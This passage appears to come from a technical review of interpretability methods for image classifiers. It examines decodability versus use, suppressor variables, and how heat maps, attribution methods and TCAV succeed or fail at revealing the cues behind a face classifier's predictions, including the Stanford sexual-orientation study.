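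Other recent work draws the same distinction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's internal activity into separate features and removes some of them. Removing those that only the probe relied on changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence from brains and artificial networks, and recommends changing the information selectively to see whether later calculations change as expected.

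Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give formal definitions as part of a five-layer framework for checking what a benchmark score measures. Let O be the input, such as a photograph, φ(O) its embedding, M the cue and f the classifier. The embedding encodes M if it carries any information about M at all. A family of readouts, such as all linear ones, decodes M if at least one of them predicts M from φ(O) with an average error below a chosen limit. The classifier uses M if, for some two values m₁ and m₂,

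P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

Here do(M = m) means setting the cue to m, rather than selecting photographs in which it already has that value. Use is a property of the classifier, unlike encoding and decodability, which are properties of the embedding.

The proof that decodability doesn't imply use needs only a two-number embedding. Let φ = (M, Z), where M is the cue and Z is independent of M, and let the classifier's output be the sign of Z. A readout can recover M exactly by copying the first number, but changing M never affects the output.

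### One kind of embedding, four classifiers

Adding correlations to a two-number embedding shows what determines whether a readout uses a decodable cue. Let *s* be the embedding's reading of stable structure, such as the width of the jaw, and *n* its reading of a nuisance cue, such as how broadly the person smiles. The classifier has to tell group 1 from group 2. Within each group, the two readings follow a joint bell curve, each with variance 1, and their correlation is r. On average, group 1 exceeds group 2 by a on *s* and by b on *n*. The best linear readout then has weights proportional to

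(a − rb, b − ra) / (1 − r²)

The first weight is for structure and the second for the cue. The product ra is the difference in smiling that the difference in jaw width would lead one to expect. The cue gets weight only if the groups' actual difference in smiling, b, is larger or smaller than that. The separation between the groups, d, and the resulting AUC are

d² = a² + (b − ra)² / (1 − r²),  AUC = Φ(d/√2)

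where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Structure alone contributes a² to the separation, and the cue adds the second term.

A readout is sensitive to the cue if its score changes when *n* changes and everything else, here *s*, stays fixed. This happens whenever the cue's weight is not zero. A readout depends on the cue if its score correlates with *n* across a set of people. Within each group, the covariance between the best readout's score and the cue is the cue weight plus r times the structure weight, which simplifies to b. The best readout therefore depends on the cue within each group exactly when the groups differ in it on average.

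The table gives four combinations of a, b and r. A probe can read the cue perfectly in all of them, because *n* is one of the two numbers in the embedding.

| Case | a, b | r | Weights (structure, cue) | AUC, cue alone | AUC, structure alone | AUC, both | Sensitivity | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | .50 | .76 | .76 | No | No |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | .64 | .64 | .69 | Yes | Yes |
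| C | 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1.56, −0.94 | .50 | .76 | .81 | Yes | No |
| D | 1, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1, 0 | .66 | .76 | .76 | No | Yes |

Case A is essentially Su and Zhang's construction. The groups smile equally and smiling is unrelated to jaw width, so giving it weight would not improve the readout. Case B is what critics of the Stanford study have in mind. One group smiles more than the other, the readout gives smiling as much weight as jaw width, and the AUC rises from .64 to .69.

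In Case C the groups smile equally, so a classifier given only the smile could do no better than chance. Yet the best readout gives smiling a large negative weight, which raises the AUC from .76 to .81. Its score is proportional to *s* − 0.6*n*, where *s* is the jaw reading and *n* is the smile, so it subtracts the part of the jaw reading that goes with the smile. This separates two men who both have a jaw reading of 0.6, on a scale where group 2 averages 0 and group 1 averages 1. The first smiles broadly (*n* = 1), and his jaw reading is the average for members of group 2 who smile that much. The second hardly smiles (*n* = −1). The average jaw reading for that smile is −0.6 in group 2 and 0.4 in group 1, so he fits group 1 much better.

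A suppressor is a variable that carries no information about the label by itself but gets weight because it helps cancel noise in other variables. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two brain recording channels. One picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier gives both channels equally strong weights although only one contains the signal. In a second example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Its correlation with the label is 0.04, but including it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

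The difference between suppressors and confounders matters when judging whether a classifier has learned something spurious. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a confounder as a variable that influences both the label and another feature, which creates a misleading association. A watermark that appears mainly on pictures of one class can be a confounder, and a classifier that relies on it may fail where the watermark is absent. A suppressor has no association with the label but helps the classifier by removing noise from another feature. A face classifier's sensitivity to smiling therefore doesn't show that the groups smile differently, or that the classifier uses smiles instead of facial structure.

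Case D is the reverse. Group 1 smiles more, and a classifier that saw only the smile would reach an AUC of .66. But the difference in jaw width fully accounts for the difference in smiling, so the smile adds nothing once the jaw reading is available, and the readout gives it no weight. The score still correlates at 0.6 with smiling within each group, because people with wider jaws smile more.

These definitions hold *s* fixed while *n* changes, which may be impossible in a photograph. Suppose the correlation of 0.6 arises because smiling raises the embedding's reading of jaw width. Making a man smile enough to raise *n* by 1 then also raises *s* by 0.6. The score stays the same in Case C, where the cue has a large weight, because the two changes cancel, and it rises by 0.6 in Case D, where the cue has no weight. If the correlation instead arises because wide-jawed people happen to smile more,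 a new smile does not change *s*, so the score changes in Case C but not in Case D. Su and Zhang's definition of use sets the cue and lets everything it affects change, so whether the cue counts as used in each case depends on why *s* and *n* are correlated.

### What the four cases imply for the Stanford study

The cue can be decoded perfectly in every case, so an investigator can't use decodability to identify which case applies. Knowing whether the cue correlates with the label isn't enough either. The groups differ in smiling in Cases B and D, but the readout is sensitive to smiling only in B. They smile equally in Cases A and C, yet the readout in C is still sensitive to smiling.

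The differences in makeup and expression between Kosinski and Wang's composite faces are evidence about dependence. For the best linear readout, a correlation between a cue and the score shows only that the groups differ in that cue in the dating photographs. The correlation would be much the same in Case B, where critics would be right about how the classifier works, and in Case D, where they would be wrong. Composites can also fail to show a cue that the classifier uses. In Case C, the high-scoring and low-scoring faces would smile equally on average, even though smiling has a weight of −0.94.

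The same caution applies to evidence in favour of structure. If a = 0, b = 1 and r = 0.6, the groups differ only in the cue, but the best weights are −0.94 for structure and 1.56 for the cue. Changing the jaw reading alone would therefore change the score, but that would not show that the groups have different jaws. Structure is the suppressor here, and its weight helps make the smile reading more accurate.

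Haufe and colleagues convert a linear classifier's weights into a pattern of covariances between its output and each input. In their second example, the weights are proportional to (1, 2) and the pattern to (1, 0), which correctly shows that the second channel contains no signal. Wilming and colleagues prove that a suppressor's value in the pattern is zero in their two-feature model, which has the same form as Case C. The pattern shows where the groups differ, but a researcher needs the weights to work out how the score would respond to a changed reading.

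Whether an embedding's nuisance cues matter to a new readout depends on the labels the readout is trained to predict. Based on their experiments, Ravichander and colleagues warn against inferring from a probe that a network uses a property for its own task. By that standard, White's probe for happy faces doesn't show that VGG-Face recognises people by their smiles. But Wang and Kosinski fitted a new readout to the embeddings, and it could use any linearly decodable cue that improved its predictions, whatever the Oxford group had trained the network to do. Ravichander and colleagues accept that probes are informative here, since they show what information an embedding makes available to a later task.

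The best readout gives a cue zero weight only if b equals ra exactly. In real photographs that would be a coincidence, so an unpenalised readout will usually have some sensitivity to any cue it can decode, though the sensitivity may be trivial. With a = 1, b = 0.1 and r = 0, the cue gets a tenth of the weight that structure gets and raises the AUC by only about .001. So if we proved that the Stanford readout responds to smiling, we would still know little about how much of its accuracy came from smiling.

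A failed probe would be stronger evidence than a successful one. If no weighted sum of the embedding's numbers correlates with the lighting, then the readout's score can't either, because it is also a weighted sum. But Su and Zhang point out that a linear probe can also fail because the sample is too small. Wang and Kosinski can't use this argument for expression, the cue that had the most opportunity to affect their result, because probes for it succeed.

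### How the LASSO penalty and compression change the answer

Wang and Kosinski compressed the embedding and fitted the regression with a LASSO penalty, so their readout was not the best linear readout of the full embedding. Either step can remove a faint cue that the best readout would have used.

A simplified calculation, which replaces the regression's measure of error with a quadratic one, shows how the penalty works. Suppose the cue is uncorrelated with structure, its reading has a standard deviation of σ, and the groups differ on it by b standard deviations. If the penalty charges λ for each unit of weight, the cue's weight is

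(bσ − λ) / σ² if bσ > λ, and 0 otherwise

In Case B, where b = 0.5, a penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers the weights of the cue and structure only from 0.5 to 0.4 if σ is 1. If σ is 0.1, then bσ is 0.05, which is less than λ, and the cue drops out of the readout. Without the penalty, the cue would have a weight of 5, which makes up for its small spread, and would contribute as much to the AUC as it does when σ is 1.

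The penalty would remove an equally faint trace of jaw shape in the same way, so it doesn't favour stable structure as such.

In Case C, the penalty removes the suppressor first. At λ = 0.375 the cue's weight reaches zero, while structure keeps a weight of 0.625 and the AUC falls back from .81 to .76. The score, which had been sensitive to the cue but not dependent on it, is now a multiple of *s*. Because *s* correlates with smiling, the score now depends on the cue even though it is no longer sensitive to it. Removing the weight on a cue can therefore create a correlation between the cue and the score.

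A zero weight is also weak evidence that an input lacks information. When two inputs carry the same signal, LASSO may keep either one and drop the other (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*). Haufe and colleagues tested several classifiers on simulated brain recordings in which they knew where the signal was. The weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty and 0.65 with LASSO, while the covariance patterns reached at least 0.96. Even the LASSO classifier gave large weights to an area that contained no signal.

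In the Stanford study, LASSO could drop any of the 500 compressed numbers, but none of them stands for a single cue. A smile shifts many of them, and its effect on the score is the sum of those shifts, each multiplied by its weight. A smile can therefore change the score even if most of the weights are zero, so counting the zero weights doesn't show which facial properties the readout ignores.

Compression removes a cue completely only if the cue's whole effect lies in the discarded directions. Compression can also mix a cue with facial structure.

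Case D is an extreme example of this merging. Suppose the groups are equally large and the analyst compresses the two readings to the single number that captures the most variation. Because jaw width and smiling rise together, that number is about 0.74*s* + 0.67*n*. The best readout of the full embedding ignored the smile, but a readout of the compressed one can't separate it from the jaw. A change in the smile reading moves the score nine-tenths as far as an equal change in the jaw reading. The AUC barely reflects this difference, falling only from .76 to .74. Keeping 500 directions merges far less than keeping one, but it can still tie a cue to structure if the discarded directions include the one that distinguishes them.

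Fitting a probe for expression to the 500 numbers would show whether expression survived the compression, but not how much of their variation it accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a speech model. Probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but these scores don't show which of the two shapes the representation more. The researchers propose reversing the probe. They predict the model's internal numbers from a set of known properties, leave out one property at a time, and measure how much of the variation then goes unexplained.

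The same method could estimate how much of the variation among the dating-site embeddings is explained by expression but not by the other measured properties. A small share would make it more plausible that compression or the penalty removed expression. But expression could still have a large effect on the score, because a regression with a mild penalty can give a large weight to a faint but useful cue.

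## What does a heat map show about the cue behind a decision?

A probe tests only the embedding, which is the same for every readout built on VGG-Face, while a heat map depends on the whole classifier, including the readout's weights. Wang and Kosinski made a heat map for the classifier that produced the Stanford scores. It is fair evidence of where in the photographs the classifier found its information, but it gives little evidence of whether that information was facial structure, expression or lighting.

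### The masking experiment

Wang and Kosinski used 100 photographs of each gender and covered part of each one with a mask of 7 by 7 pixels. They ran the masked photograph through the classifier and recorded how much the predicted probability changed, then repeated this for 1,024 mask positions. For each position, they averaged the absolute change over the photographs. If the positions didn't overlap, they formed a 32 by 32 grid, which exactly covers the 224-pixel-wide picture that VGG-Face takes, and each mask hid about a thousandth of the picture.

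In the resulting maps, red marks the positions where the mask changed the probability most, and blue marks those where it changed little. The face is mostly red and the background is blue. In their note to critics, Kosinski and Wang use the maps to respond to the suspicion that the classifier picks up something unrelated to the face. They conclude that it focused on facial areas and ignored the background.

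This kind of test can show that a classifier relies on the background. *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) describes a network that was supposed to identify individual whales by the patches of rough skin on their heads. Its developers blacked out small squares of a photograph, one at a time, and measured how much the network's probability for the correct whale changed. The map showed that the network also used the water and splashes around the animal. If the Stanford classifier had relied on something that regularly appeared in one corner of the pictures, such as a website's logo, Wang and Kosinski's maps would probably have shown it.

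Averaging over 100 photographs makes the test less sensitive to objects whose position varies between photographs. Cropping puts the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place in every picture, so their effects add up, but a revealing object in the background may be in a different place each time. If masking a lamp changes the probability by 0.3, but only one photograph has a lamp at that position, the lamp contributes only 0.003 to the average change there.

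One would also expect a red face from almost any readout of VGG-Face embeddings. The Oxford group trained the network on faces, so hiding part of a face probably changes the embedding more than hiding part of a wall. A readout trained to detect smiles, or even one with random weights, might therefore produce a similar map. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example from another image classifier, in which the maps of the evidence for a Siberian husky and for a flute in the same picture looked essentially the same. Comparing the Stanford maps with maps for a few unrelated readouts would show how much of the pattern is specific to sexual orientation.

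### Why a place on the face is not a cue

The red area of the heat map contains most of the cues in dispute. Lip shape, lipstick and a smile overlap at the mouth, and the cheeks show skin tone and the direction of the light. A cap's shadow falls on the forehead, and glasses cover the eyes. A classifier that relied entirely on such cues could ignore the background as completely as one that relied on bone structure.

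*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that estimates age from faces. For three people of different ages, the heat map highlighted the region around the eyes. The map alone could not show which features of that region the classifier had used, and a closer analysis of the network suggested that they differed each time: large irises and round eyes for a person placed in the 3–7 age group, more visible white of the eye and prominent eyebrows for one placed in the 25–32 group, and heavy wrinkles and pronounced bags under the eyes for a person over 60.

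Wang and Kosinski's heat map uses absolute changes in probability, so the mouth turns red even if masking it raises the probability in some photographs and lowers it in others. Signed changes would show whether masking the mouth affected smiling and unsmiling people differently, but not whether the smile or another difference between them, such as lipstick, was responsible.

### Cues that a small mask misses

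Masking a small square barely affects a cue that is spread over the whole picture. Suppose brighter lighting raises the readout's score from −1 to 1, which raises the probability from 27 to 73 per cent. If each of the 1,024 squares contributes equally to the increase, masking one lowers the score by about 0.002 and changes the probability by at most 0.0005. If the whole effect came from one square, masking that square could change the probability by 0.46. The cue matters equally in both cases, but only the second map would show it, as a bright red square.

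There are other cues like lighting. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a concept can be encoded across a whole image, which makes scores for individual pixels a poor way to look for it.

A classifier can depend heavily on brightness, as an experiment on medical images shows. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, after brightening a fifth of the training images in one age group. When they brightened every test image, accuracy fell from 76 to 48 per cent in one network and from 79 to 46 per cent in another. For other artificial cues, such as a printed timestamp, they measured how much of a heat map's total fell on the cue. They did not attempt this for brightness, which they called unlocalizable.

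Masking can also miss a cue that appears in several places. Suppose part of a network detects glasses by responding to whichever lens gives the stronger signal. Covering one lens changes nothing, because the other is still visible, so only covering both would reveal that the glasses matter. A smile is similarly redundant, since it shows in both corners of the mouth, the cheeks and often the eyes. Larger masks, or masks that cover several regions together, would reduce this problem, but they would make the map coarser and hide more cues at once.

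Masking a cheek with a plain square also adds sharp edges that hardly ever occur on real faces, so the network processes a picture unlike those it was trained on. The change in probability combines the loss of whatever was under the mask with the network's response to the square. That response may well be stronger on a face than on a wall, which would make the face redder on the heat map for reasons unrelated to the label. Filling the square with a blurred version of its surroundings would look less strange, but it would leave the lighting almost unchanged.

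### Two pixels and two classifiers

Even a perfectly measured map can mislead about lighting, as a picture with only two pixels shows. Let s be the contribution of facial structure, equal to 1 for members of group 1 and −1 for members of group 2. Let n be the lighting, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to the group. The light falls on the whole scene, so

face pixel = s + n,  background pixel = n

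A classifier that subtracts the background pixel from the face pixel gets

(s + n) − n = s

This difference classifier recovers structure exactly and separates the groups without error. Brighter lighting raises both pixels by the same amount, so the score stays the same. Yet the classifier's weights are 1 for the face and −1 for the background, so a map of the weights' sizes highlights the background as strongly as the face. Masking gives a similar result. When the mask replaces a pixel with its average value, 0, the mean absolute change in the score is 1.17 for the face pixel and 0.80 for the background pixel.

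Another classifier uses only the face pixel, so its score is s + n. Lighting accounts for half the variance of this score, and turning up the lights raises everyone's score. The classifier still ranks people well, with an AUC of .92. Masking the face pixel changes its score by 1.17 on average, and masking the background pixel has no effect. Its heat map would be red on the face and blue in the background, like the Stanford maps.

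A critic who inspected the two maps would therefore suspect the wrong classifier. The difference classifier uses the background only to remove the effect of lighting, which makes the background pixel a suppressor. The face-only classifier is affected by lighting because it ignores the background. So the blue background in the Stanford maps is not evidence against a role for lighting. If anything, it suggests that the classifier didn't correct for lighting by comparing the face with its surroundings, though it may have done so by comparing parts of the face with each other.

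### From weights to patterns

The two-pixel picture has the same form as the brain-recording example that Haufe and colleagues used, with lighting in place of the heartbeat. They distinguish between backward and forward models. A backward model, such as a classifier, calculates the quantity of interest from the measurements, and its weights describe how to combine them. A forward model describes how that quantity shows up in the measurements, and its coefficients form what they call an activation pattern. The weights in a backward model have to both amplify the signal and cancel noise, so the size of a weight doesn't show which of the two it does.

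Their formula for converting a linear classifier's weights into a pattern is

A = C W D⁻¹

Here W holds the weights, with one column for each output, C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and D is the covariance matrix of the outputs. With a single output, each input's value in the pattern is its covariance with the output divided by the output's variance, which is how much the input rises, on average, when the output is higher by 1.

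In the two-pixel example, the face pixel has a variance of 2, the background pixel has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The difference classifier's weights of (1, −1) become a pattern of (1, 0), with zero for the background. The face-only classifier's weights of (1, 0) become a pattern of (1, 0.5), where the background is nonzero because photographs with high scores tend to be brightly lit. The patterns therefore show that lighting contaminates the face-only classifier's score, whereas the weights wrongly suggest that it contaminates the difference classifier's.

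According to Haufe and colleagues, weights are proportional to patterns only if the inputs are uncorrelated. That is a poor assumption for photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness.

However, a pattern shows a score's statistical dependence on a cue, not its sensitivity to that cue. Suppose group 1 also tends to use brighter lighting, so that s and n have a correlation of 0.3. The difference classifier still computes s, so changing the lighting doesn't affect its score, but its pattern becomes (1.3, 0.3). The background reappears in the pattern only because the groups differ in lighting.

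Kosinski and Wang's composite faces are closer to an activation pattern than their heat maps are, because the difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring composites shows how the pixels vary with the score. That may be why the composites revealed smiles, makeup and the shadows of caps, while the masking maps showed only a red face. The two results are compatible, because the masking maps measure how much the score changes when part of the image is hidden.

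The conversion formula doesn't apply directly to the pixels of the dating photographs because VGG-Face is not linear. It does apply to the readout, but a pattern over the 500 compressed numbers would be as hard to interpret as the weights. The covariance between the score and measured properties such as brightness or smile width would be more informative.

### How other attribution methods treat the two pixels

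Masking is one of many ways to calculate a heat map. The simplest alternative is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines a saliency map as one whose bright pixels are those where a small change would most alter the score. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weights.

Maps of individual pixels tend to be noisy, so many researchers use Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer of the network. This layer has many channels, each a coarse grid of responses to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel's grid to get that channel's weight, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is smoother, but it still shows only locations in the image.

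The integrated gradients method compares the photograph with a baseline, often a black image. It moves from the baseline to the photograph in a straight line, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel. The results add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. For a linear classifier, each pixel gets its weight times its change from the baseline.

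Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a photograph, the method adds the pixels one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages the results over every possible order. The analyst must choose what to assume about the pixels not yet added. One version fills them in with typical values, as if they were unrelated to the pixels already added. Another infers them from those pixels.

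The table shows the results for a photograph of a member of group 1 in bright light (s = 1, n = 1). The face pixel is 2 and the background pixel is 1. The baseline is 0, which is each pixel's average across photographs. The difference classifier gives the photograph a score of 1, and the face-only classifier gives it 2. The masking, gradient and pattern values are the same for every photograph.

| Method | Difference classifier (face, background) | Face-only classifier (face, background) |
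|---|---|---|
| Masking, averaged over many photographs | 1.17, 0.80 | 1.17, 0 |
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Shapley values, pixels treated as unrelated | 2, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Shapley values, missing pixel inferred | 0.98, 0.02 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Activation pattern | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

Integrated gradients attribute the face-only classifier's entire score of 2 to the face pixel, although half of it comes from the lighting. The arithmetic is correct, because the classifier got everything from that pixel. But a method that gives the pixel a single number cannot show how much of the score comes from structure and how much from lighting.

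The two versions of Shapley values differ because they measure different things. The version that treats pixels as unrelated gives the background zero because the face-only classifier never uses it. The version that infers missing pixels gives it 0.5 because a bright background suggests a bright face, and so a higher score. A reader who didn't know which version produced a map could easily misread it.

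Wilming and colleagues analysed a slightly more general form of this example and found that most popular methods give importance to the suppressor. They count this as a failure because they tentatively define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. That definition makes sense for someone who wants to learn how the groups differ. But a map meant to show what the classifier calculates would be wrong to leave out the background, because the difference classifier would perform worse without it. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero importance, including activation patterns, all use the correlations in the data as well as the classifier.

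In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found this problem in a wide range of methods, but cautions that its extent in real applications is hard to estimate and may vary widely.

### Asking about a cue by name

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a network's output is to a concept the user chooses, such as stripes in pictures of zebras. It therefore tests what the cue is rather than where it appears in the image. The user collects pictures that show the concept and random pictures for comparison. A linear classifier then learns to distinguish the two sets from the network's internal numbers at some layer. Its weight vector, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector, v.

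The next step measures how the score h for a class changes when the internal numbers move slightly in that direction:

S = ∇h · v

Here ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the internal numbers. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which S is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different comparison pictures, and keep the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5.

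TCAV was tested on networks trained with pictures that had captions written on them. Its scores closely matched how much each network relied on the object and the caption, as judged by the network's accuracy on pictures without captions. People shown heat maps from the same networks correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

For the Stanford classifier, an investigator could collect smiling and unsmiling faces, calculate v from their embeddings and compare it with the readout. Because the readout is linear, its gradient is the same for every photograph, and so is S, the product of the readout's direction and v. The size of S would be more useful than the TCAV score, which depends only on the sign of S and so would be either 0 or 1 even if smiling had a trivial effect.

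However, v is the weight vector of a linear probe, and it can differ from the direction in which the cue moves the embedding. In the two-pixel example, the best probe for lighting uses only the background pixel, which equals n exactly, so v = (0, 1). With this v, TCAV wrongly gives S = −1 for the difference classifier, which lighting doesn't affect, and S = 0 for the face-only classifier, although lighting contributes half the variance of its score. Turning up the lights moves the pixels in the direction (1, 1), and using that direction correctly gives no effect on the difference classifier and a positive effect on the face-only one.

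Pahde and colleagues showed the problem using a classifier whose weights were also (1, −1) and a concept whose true direction was (1, 1). When they changed the direction of the unrelated noise, the sensitivity calculated from the probe changed too, although the true sensitivity stayed at zero. Following Haufe and colleagues, they replace the probe's weights with the covariance between each internal number and the concept label. For a yes-or-no label, this is proportional to the average embedding with the concept minus the average without it. In the two-pixel example, it gives exactly the direction (1, 1).

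The remedy also worked better in three sets of images where Pahde and colleagues could add or remove a concept and observe the true shift. In every layer of a network with a design similar to VGG-Face, the covariance vectors were closer to the true direction than the probe's weights were, although the probe was better at identifying which pictures contained the concept. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a smile probe's weights point in the direction a smile moves the embedding.

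Covariance does not separate cues that occur together, such as makeup and sex in CelebA. Photographs of the same women with and without makeup would give a much better direction for makeup, and multiplying that direction by the readout's weights would estimate how much makeup changes the score.

TCAV also tests only the cues that someone has thought of. Achtibat and colleagues' method, concept relevance propagation, starts from the network's own channels instead. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the units of the last layer according to their contributions, then divides each share among the units of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. Concept relevance propagation follows only the shares that pass through one chosen channel and produces a separate heat map for it. It also finds the pictures in which that channel mattered most, so that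 the user can see what they have in common. The researchers used this method to find the irises and wrinkles behind the three similar age maps. The user still has to name the common feature, though, and if the pictures all show smiling mouths with lipstick, it could be either the smile or the lipstick.

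## Do attribution methods find a cue that is known to have been used?

In the two-pixel example, a reader can check a heat map against the classifier's formula. This isn't possible for a trained network, and attribution methods often disagree about the same network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To find out which maps to trust, researchers add an artificial cue, such as a printed tag, to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and check whether the attributions reveal it.

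An earlier kind of test is less demanding, because a method can pass it and still miss a cue the network used. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained it on random labels, and checked whether the maps changed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts that some methods were insensitive to the weights or the labels.

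### A watermark attracts credit whether or not it was learned

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell dogs from cats, using 9,600 photographs, some with a translucent watermark. For some networks, they put the watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, which made it a useful cue. For others, they put it on half the pictures of each animal or left it out of training. The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it, as their AUC was .92 on similar pictures but fell to .79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs. The other networks stayed between .85 and .90 on every test set.

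The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. The methods included integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and a version of SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Pixels in the watermark's area received about twice the importance of the average pixel when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. This happened with all the networks, even those trained only on pictures without watermarks.

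The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained with a useful or a useless watermark explained only 2 or 3 per cent. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it. Integrated gradients did too, except in networks trained without watermarks. One likely reason is that integrated gradients depend on each pixel's distance from the baseline, and if the baseline is zero, reversing the scale changes which pixels are far from it.

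A second experiment is closer to the problem of lighting in face photographs. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on lightness, since their AUC fell from .97 to .64 when lightness no longer matched the label. For four of the five methods, the share of importance given to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation, depended mostly on the brightness of the test picture and was much the same whether or not the network had learned the cue. Only deconvolution, an older method that traces signals back through the network, responded differently to altered pictures when the network had learned to use lightness.

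These results undermine the inference from "the map highlights the watermark" to "the network learned that the watermark predicts dogs", but they are less damaging to the claim that the watermark affects the score. Networks trained without watermarks may still react to one, and the AUC of these networks fell from .90 to .87 when half the test pictures had it. Networks trained with a useless watermark may need to subtract it from the image to classify the animal underneath, which would make it a suppressor. In both cases, a map that highlights the watermark could correctly show that it affects the score, but a user couldn't tell from the map whether the network had learned a shortcut.

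### Tags, stripes and blur

People usually turn to heat maps because they don't know which cue to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of the predictions switched to the cue's class, and as ignoring it if fewer than 10 per cent did.

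They compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for tagged images. Each pair lists the figure for networks that relied on the tag, followed by the figure for networks that ignored it.

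| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation (keeps only positive signals) | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag, but almost as clearly when the network ignores it as when the network uses it. For dog breeds, the gradient map was closer to the ideal for a network that ignored the tag than for one that relied on it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already found that some methods were prone to such false positives.

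The heat maps of networks that relied on blur scored only 0.13 to 0.35. A table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The paper concludes that the methods struggle with blur, which matches the lower figures. TCAV, which tests a concept the user names, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

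Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on an artefact, the median rating was 3 among participants who saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 among those who saw no explanation, whether or not they were warned about possible artefacts. Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV results rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

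The maps did have some effect. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated a sound classifier 4, and the maps lowered confidence in the faulty one without exposing its fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the wider conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for unsuspected cues. It also proposes a common measure for comparing explanations.

### When only the planted cue can help

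Adebayo and colleagues' check shows that the tag can override other evidence, but the network may also use the bones in the X-ray. If it does, a map that marks both would be right but would score badly against the ideal. *XAI-Units* (2025) similarly warns that a model trained imperfectly on artificial data may not use the features its designers intended.

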